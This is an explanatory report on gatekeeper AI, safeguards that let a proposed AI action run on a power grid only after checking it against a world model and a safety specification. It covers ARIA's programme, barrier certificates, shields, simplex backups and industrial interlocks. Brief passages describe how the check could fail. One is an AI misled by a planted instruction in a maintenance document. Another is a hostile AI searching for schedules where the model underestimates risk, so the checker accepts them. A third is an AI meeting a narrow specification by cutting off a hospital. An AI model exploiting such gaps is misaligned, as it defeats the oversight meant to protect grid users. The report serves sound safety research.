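# Gatekeeper AI: How a Proof-Checking Safeguard Works and How Far Its Authority Could Spread

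## What a gatekeeper AI is and why its reach matters

A gatekeeper AI is a safeguard that stands between another AI system and whatever that system could affect. When the other system proposes an action, the gatekeeper allows it only if a check against a mathematical model of the world shows that the action meets a written safety requirement. Researchers developed the idea to get useful work out of very capable AI without having to trust it, and they picked physical infrastructure, including electricity grids, as a sensible place to try it. Some of them also hoped that the most powerful AI would one day run only behind such gates. Extending the gate from one grid to everything AI does would turn an engineering device into something closer to an institution of government.

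The electricity grid is a good first example. Supply has to match demand from moment to moment, so the operator uses a dispatch schedule to set how much each power station generates and when. If an AI draws up the schedule, it may well find a cheaper one than human planners would. It may also overload a transmission line, either by mistake or because somebody planted a false instruction in a maintenance document that the AI took as input. A second system therefore checks the schedule before it reaches the power stations. This system uses a model of the network to calculate the power flows the schedule would produce and compares them with the network's limits. If the flows are within the limits, the schedule runs. Otherwise, the power stations receive nothing and the case goes to a human operator.

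Safeguards that let AI help balance the electricity grid could save money. Balancing Britain's grid cost £7 billion in 2022/3, according to *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government body that funds high-risk research. Yet grid operators have held back from using a promising kind of AI that coordinates large numbers of small devices at the edge of the network, because it lacks safety guarantees, according to the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex project to address lack of rigorous AI safeguarding*.

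In *TwinGridShield*, Rafy (2026) built a small working version of such a gate, which handles single commands rather than whole schedules. An AI may ask to change a generator's output, open a branch (take a line out of service), cut off some customers' supply, or do nothing. The AI holds no credentials for the equipment, so every command must pass through a checker, which calculates the resulting power flows on a standard test network of 14 junctions, five generators and 20 branches. In 500 trials that imitated an attack, a random command generator standing in for the AI proposed 421 unsafe commands, and the checker released none of them.

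Rafy points out that the same model was used to check the commands and to define which ones were unsafe, so that score shows only that the code works as intended. The trials that gave the checker inaccurate information about the grid are more informative. When customers' demand differed from the measurements by up to 20% in either direction, the checker let through 5.6% of the unsafe commands. When the lines could carry 20% less than the model assumed, it let through about 30% of them.

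### The parts of a gate, and its remit

The names for the parts come from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect the outside world, including the uncertainties. A safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. A verifier establishes whether the AI, or a particular action, meets the specification relative to the world model. In Rafy's system, the world model is a set of power-flow equations with the current state of the network filled in. The specification is a list of limits on lines, generators and lost supply. The verifier is the short program that solves the equations and compares the answer with the list.

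Specifications can be much subtler than a list of limits. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding document of ARIA's programme, gives the example of a ceiling on the probability that an AI controller injures someone who would have stayed unhurt had the AI done nothing. To check that, a verifier needs a model that covers people as well as power lines and can predict what would have happened without the AI's actions.

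Proof-checking is worth the trouble because tests cover only the situations somebody thought to try. Dalrymple argues that the usual safety evaluations can give confidence that a problem exists but very little confidence that none does. A proof, where one is available, covers every situation the model describes, but no others. The 30% in Rafy's trials reflects that limit.

The gate's remit is the set of actions and systems that need its approval. For Rafy's checker, that means four kinds of command on one small network. Scope growth is any widening of the remit, whether engineers find that the gate cannot work without it or people decide they want it.

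### A guardian that proposes nothing

A gatekeeper doesn't initiate any actions, so it would sit idle if the planning AI sent no schedules. But nothing within its remit can happen without its approval, which makes it a kind of guardian.

The safeguard depends on arrangements outside the software. Rafy proves that no command the checker releases will take the modelled grid outside its limits. The proof assumes that the model is accurate, that every request passes through the checker, and that the equipment obeys only the commands the checker releases. The last two assumptions hold only if someone removes every other means of controlling the equipment. The people who control access to the equipment therefore decide how far the gatekeeper's authority extends, and they could in principle withdraw it.

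A veto can still shape events a great deal. If a gate rejects nine out of ten schedules, whoever wrote its specification has heavily influenced the outcome, even though the gate did not choose the tenth. A refusal can also do harm, since blocking a flawed remedy for an overloaded line leaves the line overloaded. When Rafy's checker gets a bad command, it takes no action except to alert a human or a separately certified controller. Dalrymple wanted a less efficient backup policy with stronger guarantees to take over when the verifier could not approve the main one.

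An AI that pursued its own goals on humanity's behalf would be very different from a proof-checking gatekeeper. The Future of Life Institute's *Summary of 12 AI Aftermath Scenarios*, which condenses a chapter of Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, includes a "benevolent dictator", an AI that runs society and enforces strict rules. Such a system would decide what ought to happen and then bring it about. Tegmark's list also includes a "Gatekeeper", a superintelligence with the goal of preventing anyone from creating another superintelligence while interfering as little as necessary. Even with so little interference, it would not be a gate in the sense used for power grids, because it would have to seek out rival projects and stop them without waiting for anyone to submit a proposal.

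Dalrymple described the gatekeeper as "a targeted AI whose job is to fully understand" the consequences of another AI's behaviour, which is a demanding job for a checking program. In the design, AI models help write the world model and the specification, other AI models search for proofs, and a training process turns a powerful model into one that is easier to verify. "Gatekeeper" in that document sometimes means this whole workflow, including the production of the system to be checked. Only the final check can veto a system, but an AI that drafts the world model has some influence over what that check will catch, so Dalrymple required teams of humans to audit the models.

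### Where the idea comes from

The idea has two main sources, both the work of David Dalrymple, a software engineer who writes online as "davidad". In December 2022, Dalrymple's *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* proposed separating jobs that a single AI agent would otherwise combine: modelling the world and eliciting what people want from it, planning, and acting in real time. The post was a rough draft of a plan to "end the acute risk period", meaning the years in which advanced AI could cause an irreversible catastrophe. By March 2024, Dalrymple had added a note saying that the thesis of a new programme at the British research agency ARIA had made the post largely outdated. The Next Web's *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024) reported that the programme, Safeguarded AI, made its public debut on 11 April 2024 with a budget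 of £59 million (DARPA is the Pentagon's research agency). In May, Dalrymple and colleagues, including the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, named the wider family of designs "guaranteed-safe AI".

The gatekeeper is no longer the centre of ARIA's plans. In a November 2025 interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, said that frontier AI was improving faster than expected, so the programme would put its effort into a broader toolkit for mathematical assurance. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall. Nora Ammann, Dalrymple's successor, set out the revised programme, which focuses first on cybersecurity, in a new thesis of May 2026 that kept the old title, *Safeguarded AI*. Ammann also wrote that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow had become less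 likely.

Dalrymple's 2024 thesis suggests both a limited and a broad reach for gatekeeper AIs. The promised demonstration was to take place "in at least one narrow domain", and each gatekeeper was to hold an AI to guardrails agreed for a given application. The thesis also aims to show that the workflow can be a "viable, universal solution" for safeguarding many valuable uses of AI, and looks ahead to a "global assurance mechanism". These aims are compatible if the method is universal but each gatekeeper covers only its own application, which is probably the most natural reading. It is much less clear that gatekeepers would stay that limited once the method worked.

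A gatekeeper AI can have too little reach as well as too much. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that a technical solution is not enough unless it is adopted globally. A gatekeeper on a power grid does nothing about a dangerous AI that somebody runs elsewhere without one. But the wider a gatekeeper's authority, the more depends on its specification, and Dalrymple saw a substantial risk that specifications would not properly account for everyone they affect. A wrong line limit causes trouble on one network, while a wrong definition of harm adopted by a whole economy would cause errors everywhere at once, and there might be nobody left outside the system to notice.

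### Three ways a remit can widen

**More of the world in the model.** Dalrymple and colleagues ask that the model cover every future effect relevant to the specification, though not the whole world, so the specification determines how large the model must be. Specifying that no power line carries more than its rating requires a map of the network, while specifying that no one comes to harm requires information about which customers depend on a ventilator at home. Connections between systems can also enlarge the model. In one of Dalrymple's examples, a lockdown during an epidemic changes the demand on the power grid, so a model of the epidemic may need to be connected to a model of the grid.

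A gatekeeper AI can model something without having authority over it. The gate for a power grid, for example, needs a wind forecast but cannot control the wind. The difficulty starts when the model includes things that other people control. Suppose the proof that a schedule is safe assumes that a large data centre will not raise its demand by more than 50 megawatts within the hour. The verifier can allow for the worst the data centre might do, but it will then refuse some schedules that would have turned out fine. Alternatively, the grid operator can ask the data centre to submit its own large changes in demand to the gate for approval. The operator would then be claiming authority over part of someone else's business to solve a modelling problem.

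**A gatekeeper's remit grows directly when more kinds of action need its approval.** An operator who has come to rely on a gate for power dispatch might extend it to maintenance shutdowns, then to plans for new transmission lines. Dalrymple's list of possible applications runs from real-time power dispatch through medical devices and air traffic control to the planning of research and "complex business processes". Each addition needs its own specification, and these get harder to write. For example, nobody can define an unsafe research plan as precisely as engineers can define an overloaded line.

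Expanding a gatekeeper's reach is different from making progress in verification. Ammann uses "scope" for the kinds of system that people can model and verify formally, and wants it to expand from deterministic systems to uncertain ones and from pure software to software connected to physical machinery. That would widen what a gatekeeper could check, but whether anyone must submit to the check is a separate decision. Better tools do remove one obstacle to requiring it, since a regulator can hardly demand a proof that no one knows how to produce.

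A gatekeeper's reach grows as more actors are required to use it. One utility may install a gatekeeper by choice. A regulator may then require every utility to install one, and governments may agree to require the same of every developer of powerful AI. Dalrymple hoped for something like this last step, in which the leading players would commit to using superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees.

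Gatekeepers could be used everywhere without one central machine. There would be thousands of them, each with its own owner. Dalrymple wanted the modelling language and the proof-checking software to be open to all, so that different parties could verify certificates from each other's AI systems and confirm compliance with internationally agreed norms. Because every gatekeeper would apply those norms, whoever could write and amend them would have authority over the whole system.

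A gate can widen in one of these respects and stay narrow in the others. A national grid gate might use models of weather, traffic and factory output but check only one operator's dispatch schedules. A law might require every AI operator in a country to use a gate, but only for one command, such as opening a circuit breaker. Different people also make each decision. Engineers enlarge a world model when their proofs fail without the extra detail. A system's owner or regulator decides which actions need approval. Requiring an unwilling company to use a gate takes a law, and requiring a foreign company to use one takes a treaty or other pressure.

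## How a gatekeeper checks a proposed action

Before an AI proposes a schedule for the grid, people should have built a model of the grid, audited it and written down what counts as safe. The AI then proposes a schedule, or a policy, which is a rule that picks an action for every situation. Another AI looks for a proof that the proposal is safe, and a small program checks the proof. If the proof holds, the schedule or policy runs while a monitor compares the grid with the model, and a backup controller can take over. Dalrymple set out this sequence in 2024. Engineers have tried most of the steps separately, usually on problems far smaller than a national grid.

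### The model and its unknowns

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0 to level 5 by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. Level 0 has no explicit model. Level 1 is a simulator trained on data, whose workings nobody can inspect. At level 2, machine learning produces models of cause and effect, and people test whether they give enough weight to the models scientists already use. At level 3, human experts audit the models in full. Level 4 requires a formal proof that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no model, because the safety claim holds in every possible world. Dalrymple's programme aimed for levels 2 to 4.

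A single system can mix levels. Engineers can model the heating of a power line rigorously because it follows well-understood physics, but nobody can model the customers at the end of the line that way. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model could contain a set of possible behaviours for each person, without guessing which is most likely, and that the verifier should then prove the schedule safe for all of those behaviours.

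A gate can treat probabilities the same way. Suppose a proposed schedule has a 0.1% chance of overloading a line under one credible forecast of tomorrow's wind and a 0.7% chance under another, and the limit is 0.5%. A gate that averaged the two would get 0.4% and approve the schedule. That average assumes the forecasts are equally likely to be right, which nobody has evidence for. If the forecast that gives 0.7% is right, the approved schedule exceeds the limit.

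A more careful gate keeps both forecasts in a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions grouped together because nobody can say which is right. It approves a schedule only if the schedule meets the limit under every distribution in the set, so this one fails. The set usually also includes all mixtures of the forecasts, but here the gate only needs to check the two forecasts themselves, because the chance of an overload under a mixture always lies between the chances under those two. Dalrymple also wanted such sets for the more basic reason that some ranges of possibilities come with no probabilities at all. The ways an attacker might tamper with a substation are probably an example.

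Using a credal set causes more good schedules to fail the gatekeeper's check. As the set widens, it becomes more tempting to narrow it by making other people's decisions, such as a data centre's plans, subject to the gatekeeper's approval.

### The specification

The specification for the grid might require that the probability of any line exceeding its rating within 24 hours be at most 0.005. Dalrymple and colleagues rate specifications on a scale from 0 to 7. This one is level 3, a hand-written rule for a limited property that is fairly easy to formalise. Level 1 relies on human judges, and level 2 relies on an opaque AI that interprets instructions in ordinary language. Level 4 uses formal logic but leaves neural networks to recognise things like an injured person. At level 5, AI assembles the specification from parts that people have audited, and at level 6, people write comprehensive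 safety rules by hand. A level 7 specification would encode everything humans might want in every context.

This scale was meant to measure safety, but it also tracks a gatekeeper's reach fairly closely. Level 3 is enough for a gatekeeper that controls power lines, but one that controls everything that happens in an economy would need a specification near the top of the scale, and nobody has written one.

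To apply Dalrymple's ceiling on harm, a verifier has to compare two versions of the same day. Both have the same weather and the same equipment faults, but the AI acts in only one of them. The specification limits the probability that someone gets hurt in that version and not in the other:

P(hurt if the AI acts, and unhurt if it does nothing) ≤ ε

This comparison avoids blaming the AI for a storm that would have hurt people anyway, but its result depends on what "nothing" means. The AI's action faces a strict test if yesterday's schedule would keep running when the AI does nothing, but almost any action will look harmless if doing nothing would leave the grid with no schedule and cause a blackout. The problem would get worse as operators came to depend on the AI, because fewer people could run the grid without it. Whoever chooses the baseline has a lot of influence over what the gate lets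 through.

Dalrymple and colleagues also require a specification that an AI can satisfy completely. A 0.5% limit on overloads qualifies because an AI that meets it has nothing left to gain, unlike a running safety score with no maximum, which the AI could always push higher. They worry about this open-ended optimisation because most formal definitions of safety are stand-ins for something vaguer, and a stand-in that works well in ordinary conditions can fail once a powerful optimiser makes it a target.

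### The search for a certificate

The AI now has to produce a verifiable policy, and the verifier can help train the AI. When the verifier finds a situation in which the policy breaks the specification, the developers can add that situation to the training data. They can also limit the AI during training to actions the verifier would accept, so that it spends no time on the others.

An AI then searches for a certificate. Dalrymple's certificates typically state that if some condition holds at one time, the probability of some other condition holding at a later time lies within a given range. Finding a certificate can take an enormous amount of computing, but checking one is comparatively easy, just as multiplying the factors of a long number is easier than finding them. So nobody has to trust the AI that does the search, because the checker rejects a bad proof whether the AI made a mistake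 or was trying to deceive. Dalrymple and colleagues think the checker could be as short as a few hundred lines of human-written code.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" rates verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10. Levels 1 to 5 are increasingly thorough kinds of testing. At levels 6 and 7, the method would cover every case if it ran forever, and level 8 adds a bound on how much it has missed when it stops. Level 9 is a sound upper limit on the probability of failure, and level 10 requires a proof short enough for people to read. The paper calls for level 8 or above for a strong guarantee. It considers level 9 good enough for a formal proof, because people need to understand only the proof checker.

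In *Neural Model Checking* (2024), Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues applied this division of labour to computer hardware. They trained a neural network to assign a number to each state of a circuit. The number must never rise, and it must fall every time a certain warning event occurs. Since it can't fall forever, the event can happen only a limited number of times, which is enough to prove that the circuit meets its specification. The network was trained on random runs of the circuit, so it could easily have been wrong about states that didn't appear in those runs. A conventional solver then checked the two rules for every possible state and returned any counterexample for more training.

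This method completed on average 11% more tasks than the leading commercial tool within time limits of up to five hours. But the solver is itself a large program, so ideally it would give the gate a step-by-step record that a smaller program could check. Dalrymple's list of useful certificates includes such records.

### A worked example: one day on the grid

Hardware either meets its specification or doesn't. Grids involve chance, so they need a certificate that deals in probabilities. One of the simplest is a barrier function, which gives each state of the grid a danger score, B. For the day's schedule, B has to meet four conditions:

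- It is never negative.
- It is at least 1 in every unsafe state, meaning any state with an overloaded line.
- It is at most 0.001 when the day begins.
- From any safe state, its expected value one minute later is at most c higher than its value now.

These conditions limit the chance of an overload at any time in the next N minutes:

P(overload within N minutes) ≤ 0.001 + cN

To see why, imagine running the same day many times and stopping each run as soon as a line overloads. The average score starts at no more than 0.001 and rises by no more than c a minute, so after N minutes it is at most 0.001 + cN. Every run that ended in an overload has a score of at least 1, and no run has a score below zero, so the share of runs that ended in an overload can't be larger than the average score. *Piecewise Stochastic Barrier Functions* (2024) states the same rule in general form, with any starting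 value in place of 0.001.

A day has 1,440 minutes, so if c is 0.000001, the bound is 0.001 + 0.00144, or 0.00244. That is below the limit of 0.005, so the schedule runs. Suppose the AI then proposes a cheaper schedule that loads the lines more heavily, and the best certificate it can find has a c of 0.00001. The bound becomes 0.001 + 0.0144, or 0.0154. That is above the limit, so the gate refuses the schedule and the backup controller takes over.

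The 1.54% is an upper bound, so the true risk of overloading a line could be far lower, and a better barrier function might prove it. The AI could also request approval for a shorter period. With the same c of 0.00001, the bound stays within 0.005 for 400 minutes, so the gate could approve the first six hours and 40 minutes of the schedule. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that shorter approvals make verification easier. But if the gate renewed its approval through the day on the same terms, the permitted risks would add up to about 1.8%. Somebody has to decide whether the limit applies to each approval or to the whole day.

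If the model contains a credal set, the expected rise in the score must be at most c under every distribution in the set. The bound then holds even if the true distribution changes from minute to minute, as long as it stays within the set.

With this method, nobody has to simulate the day. *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions* (2022) explains that the conditions concern only single states and single steps, yet they lead to a conclusion about the whole period. But there are infinitely many states to check. One solution is to make B a polynomial and restate each condition as a claim that some other polynomial is never negative. If the AI can write that polynomial as a sum of squares, the claim must be true, and the checker only has to multiply out the squares and compare the result with the polynomial. According to *Piecewise Stochastic Barrier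 Functions*, this approach becomes very conservative when the safe region has an awkward shape. *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions* (2022) uses a neural network as the score, which can fit such shapes better but takes more work to verify.

*Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification* (2026) considers systems that change continuously while random noise pushes them in every direction. It proves that, under some technical conditions, a polynomial barrier exists whenever such a system meets its safety limit with a margin. This gives some reassurance that the search for a barrier isn't hopeless, though the paper leaves finding barriers in large systems to future work.

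A barrier function of this kind also treats a single overload as a failure. Real equipment can often tolerate a brief one, so an operator might prefer to limit how many minutes a line spends above its rating, but that limit is harder to verify. *Quantitative Verification of Constrained Occupation Time for Stochastic Discrete-time Systems* (2026) notes that some methods for repeated events add counters to the model, which then grows with the number of events.

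### Proving a policy or checking each action

The certificate above covers one schedule for one day, but a proof can also cover an entire policy before anyone uses it. In *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (2022), Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues trained a controller together with a certificate that it would reach a target while avoiding unsafe states. The certificate assigns each state a score that starts at no more than 1, is at least some larger number λ in any unsafe state, and on average falls at every step until the system reaches the target. The chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is therefore at most 1/λ. For a limit of 0.005, λ would have to be 200. The method can also check an existing controller or adjust one that fails, and the researchers tested it on three control tasks.

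Longer tasks are harder to verify. In *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023) trained a controller to navigate nine rooms despite random disturbances. A direct proof for the whole journey failed, but they succeeded by dividing it into stages, proving each stage separately and combining the results. The risks also accumulate, so the researchers needed a tighter bound for each stage. If ten stages each have a 99% guarantee, the guarantee for the whole journey is only about 90%.

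A checker that evaluates each action as it comes up has less to prove, because it starts from the grid's current state instead of every possible state. Dalrymple recommended this approach where checking every case in advance would take an exponential amount of computing. **Shielding**, one version of it, calculates how risky each available action is and blocks the riskiest ones.

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, tested a shield on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player around a maze. For each possible move, they calculated the lowest achievable probability that a ghost would catch the player within ten steps. The shield blocked any move that exceeded the safest move's risk by more than a set ratio, which the researchers could adjust. At a setting of 0.5, for example, the shield blocks moves with more than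 twice the minimum risk.

During 300 training games on the smallest Pac-Man board, which had one ghost, the shield raised the share of wins from 4% to 84%. In a simulated warehouse, it raised a forklift's success rate from 16% to 71%. But on the largest Pac-Man board, which had four ghosts, the program never won, with or without the shield. Looking ten steps ahead wasn't enough for the shield to stop the ghosts from surrounding the player.

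The calculation also assumes that the player will make the safest possible moves afterwards, and an AI may not. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, showed that such shields don't guarantee any overall limit on risk, because an AI can take several permitted risks that add up to too much. (MDPs, or Markov decision processes, are models in which each action leads to the next state with a known probability.)

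They also proved that no shield can both guarantee a limit on the probability of failure and let through every policy that meets it. Suppose tomorrow is equally likely to be windy or calm, and the limit is 50%. An AI that would cause a failure only on a windy day meets the limit, as does one that would cause a failure only on a calm day. An AI that would cause a failure in either case exceeds it. If the day is windy and the AI proposes the disastrous action, the request doesn't show whether the same AI would also have caused a failure on a calm day. The shield may therefore let through the AI that always fails if it allows the action, or interfere with one that meets the limit if it blocks it.

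To allow more, a gate therefore needs to examine the AI's whole policy, including what it would have done in situations that never came up. Otherwise it has to commit to allowing certain risks and refuse the rest, which is roughly how Heck and colleagues' new shields work. In a simulated drone delivery task with a 20% limit on failure, an older type of shield let a reckless drone fail 24% of the time. One of the new shields kept failures to 20% while allowing 66% of the drone's choices, compared with only 21% for a shield that blocked all avoidable risk. On a grid with many users, deciding which risks to allow would sometimes mean choosing between customers.

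### What happens after a refusal

If a system has to keep acting, a gatekeeper that blocks a bad action also needs a safe one to replace it. Engineers have long used the **simplex architecture** for this. A capable but unproven controller normally runs the system, and a decision module hands control to a simpler backup when the system gets close to danger. In the traditional version, engineers have to prove beforehand that the backup is safe, which can be very difficult. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) presents a version that doesn't require that proof. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls or responds to physical processes.)

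In this design, the decision module always holds a plan that it has already checked and that would keep the system safe indefinitely. At each step, the main controller proposes a command, and the backup controller extends it into a new plan. The module checks the new plan against a model of the system. If the plan is safe, the module adopts it and carries out the proposed command. If the plan is unsafe or the check takes too long, the module continues with the old plan. The system starts with a safe plan and only replaces it with another safe one, so it provably stays safe even if both controllers are faulty, as long as the model is accurate.

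The researchers tested this on simulated F-16 fighter jets flying towards each other, which had to stay at least 1,500 feet apart. With three aircraft, an existing collision-avoidance system let two of them pass within 175 feet, while the new design kept them at least 1,602 feet apart. With four aircraft, the new design was less intrusive, letting them come within 1,600 feet of each other when the existing system forced them to stay 5,342 feet apart. In a separate test with seven robots, checking a plan took about two milliseconds or less, even with uncertain sensor readings or random disturbances.

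A permanently safe plan is harder to define for a power grid. A self-driving car can pull over and stop, and an aircraft can circle until someone intervenes, but a grid has to keep supplying electricity. Its backup controller would probably run spare power stations and keep the lines lightly loaded, at some extra cost. The backup controller also needs a certificate, preferably one that holds in a wider range of conditions than the main controller's.

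A runtime monitor checks whether the certificate still applies. Suppose the proof assumed that demand would stay within 5% of the forecast, and the meters now show a 9% difference. No line has overloaded, but the proof no longer covers the current conditions, so the monitor should hand control to the backup. Ammann wants developers to certify the main controller, the monitor and the backup together, since a fault in switching between them could undo the guarantees for each part.

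### What the proof leaves out

**The model can be wrong.** The bound of 0.00244 holds only for the modelled grid, but Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for errors in the model. If the chance of the model being wrong is at most ε at each step, the chance of it being right for all n steps is at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose the grid model fails in one minute out of every 100,000, or about once every ten weeks. The chance of at least one failure during a day is then about 1.4%, nearly three times the limit of 0.5%. The certificate already allows a risk of 0.00244, so the model could fail no more than about once every thirteen months if the total risk is to stay within the limit.

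Even that may be too optimistic, because it assumes the AI encounters the model's errors only by chance. An AI that searches through thousands of schedules for the cheapest one may favour those for which the model underestimates the risk, because they look safe at a low cost. A hostile AI could search for them deliberately. Its certificate would still be valid, so the proof checker would accept it.

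**The specification can be wrong.** The one in the worked example limits only overloads, so an AI could satisfy it by cutting off a hospital whenever a line came close to its rating. The operator could add a rule about lost supply, as Rafy did, but the proof will never cover harms that nobody thought to include. As AI takes over more of the proof-finding, Ammann expects the need for trust to concentrate in specifications and assumptions, so people will have to audit these with particular care.

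**Sensors can be faulty.** The starting score depends on measurements of the grid. If a sensor reads too low and the true score is 0.01 instead of 0.001, the bound for the day rises from 0.00244 to 0.01144, more than twice the limit. Engineers can allow for ordinary measurement error by proving safety for a range of starting states, as Mehmood and colleagues did with their robots. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) describes a shield that accounts for noisy sensor readings when it estimates how safe an action is. Neither method helps much if a sensor is broken or controlled by an attacker in a way the model doesn't include. The runtime monitor might detect the problem, but only if it has an independent source of data.

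### How large a system anyone has verified

There is no agreed ranking of verified systems, and a system's size means little without knowing how much the verification proves. Jansen and colleagues handled a Pac-Man model with about a trillion states by splitting it into many pieces of around a million states each. But Heck and colleagues later showed that shields of that type don't guarantee an overall limit, and they provided such a guarantee for models with up to 87,000 states.

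One of the larger tests involving physical movement, by Mehmood and colleagues, used 15 aircraft with a total of 240 continuously changing variables. The aircraft stayed at least 1,500.5 feet apart, just above the required 1,500. The decision module simulated one plan at a time from the aircraft's actual positions, which is a much smaller job than proving a controller safe from every position the aircraft could be in. The proofs of whole policies by Žikelić and colleagues cover far simpler tasks, such as the nine rooms.

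Verification is further along for computers. Giacobbe and colleagues tested a method on 194 standard hardware problems which can prove that a circuit will behave correctly for an unlimited time. But conventional tools can take days to verify even a small part of a circuit. In software, Ammann points to seL4, the verified core of an operating system, which withstood sustained attacks by testers on real machines, including a crewed helicopter. Such proofs have historically taken disproportionately more effort as programs get larger, and Ammann is betting that AI will change that.

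None of these examples is close to a national grid, let alone an economy. In May 2026, Ammann wrote that it might not be practical to directly prove that a neural network would keep a power grid stable. For systems like that, the programme hopes to use certificates that are themselves neural networks. AI would do the search, and a small program would check the result.

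## Gates that have stayed narrow: industrial interlocks, pre-trade checks and agent permissions

Gates that can veto a machine's actions are already common. Chemical plants use them on valves, stockbrokers on orders, and software companies have begun to use them on AI agents. Most contain no world model and compare a few numbers or names with a fixed list of limits. Some are compulsory across a whole industry, yet none has come to govern anything outside its own industry, so they offer some evidence about what keeps a gate's authority narrow.

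### Safety systems in a chemical plant

A safety instrumented system is a set of sensors, a controller and valves or switches that brings dangerous equipment to a safe state. Lundteigen (2026), in *Safety Instrumented Systems*, a university course text, gives the example of a tank in which the pressure can rise too far. An ordinary control system keeps the pressure in its normal range. A separate sensor sends readings to a separate computer, the logic solver, which compares them with a fixed trip point. If the pressure is above that point, the logic solver signals a small control valve, usually by switching its power off, and the main shutdown valve closes, stopping the flow. Designers can also fit the shutdown valve with a spring that closes it if the power fails.

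This function is a trip, because it acts once a hazard has begun to develop. Interlocks act earlier. According to the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), they prevent an operator or a control system from doing something that might start a hazard. For example, an interlock might keep a vessel's lid locked while the vessel is under pressure. Interlocks are the closest industrial counterpart to a gatekeeper AI, since both block an action before it happens.

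Either kind of protection has to work when the ordinary controller fails. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the main standards, which are IEC 61508 for general use and IEC 61511 for the process industry. The 2003 edition of IEC 61511, since replaced, required the ordinary controller to be separate and independent from the protection system unless the controller met the same safety standard (IEC, 2003). The two systems could share a sensor only if its failure would not disable the protection, and they needed a further risk analysis if that failure could also cause the hazard. A gatekeeper AI that took its measurements from the AI it was checking would not be independent in this way.

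The standards also set bands for how often a safety function may fail. There are four safety integrity levels (SILs), with one scale for functions needed no more than once a year and another for functions needed more often or all the time:

| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour, if needed often or constantly |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
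| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Suppose a tank would burst once every five years without protection. A SIL 2 function that fails one time in 200 would reduce that to once every thousand years. Process plants mostly use SIL 1 and SIL 2, and they add further layers of protection when they need more. Under IEC 61511, designers had to avoid relying on a single SIL 4 function where they reasonably could, because such performance is hard to achieve and maintain. Even SIL 1 compares well with a human, since HSE typically assumes that an operator responding to a hazard will fail to take the right action about one time in ten.

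In the earlier grid example, the bound in the gatekeeper's certificate, 0.00244, was the chance of an overload if the grid behaved as modelled. A SIL instead covers the chance that the protective equipment won't work when needed, perhaps because a valve has stuck. A gatekeeper would need both figures, since a correct refusal is useless if the switch that should enforce it is broken. Engineers can learn little from either figure about mistakes in the specification, and IEC noted that they can assess many such systematic causes of failure only by judgement.

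Some safety systems cover a whole site. An emergency shutdown system can close valves across a plant, stop the main generators and sound the alarms, and in the worst cases it later cuts the backup power too. But it needs very little information to act. Someone presses a button, or the detectors confirm a fire or a gas leak, and the system carries out a response that engineers planned in advance.

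Lundteigen points out that if a single logic solver ran both the emergency system and the local ones, one fault could disable every layer of protection at once. Regulators and standards bodies therefore require the systems to be sufficiently independent, which favours several small gates over one large one.

The planned response on an oil platform is to shut down, but a nuclear plant has to keep its cooling water running. The IEC also told designers to identify states that are safe separately but dangerous together, such as several vessels releasing gas into the same flare. Even a simple trip can therefore have effects some distance away, which engineers work out once, during design, for a single site.

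Railway signalling is more like a gatekeeper that has to approve everything. Lundteigen explains that it has no separate control system because the safety functions are part of normal operation. The signalling system gives trains the green light and moves the points. It has to meet SIL 4 because there is no other layer behind it. Although it approves every movement, it has not gained any authority beyond the railway.

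The engineering method has spread much further than any of the gates. Industries have adapted IEC 61508 for process plants, nuclear power, cars, railways and machinery without having to share a gate. Voting on a third edition closed on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The summary of changes in IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) includes a clarification on AI, but limits the related requirements to hazard and risk analysis.

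### Pre-trade checks and the Knight Capital loss

In financial markets, the gate is a check on each order before it reaches an exchange. US brokers could once let customers trade under the broker's identity without this check, an arrangement known as "naked" access. Some accepted a customer's assurance that controls were in place. In *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), the US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, calculated that an algorithm sending 1,000 faulty orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, would send $720 million worth in two minutes.

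The resulting Market Access Rule, or Rule 15c3-5, ended naked access. A broker with direct access to an exchange or similar trading system must have controls designed to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or that look like mistakes. With limited exceptions, those controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a customer can't switch them off to trade faster. The broker must review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule.

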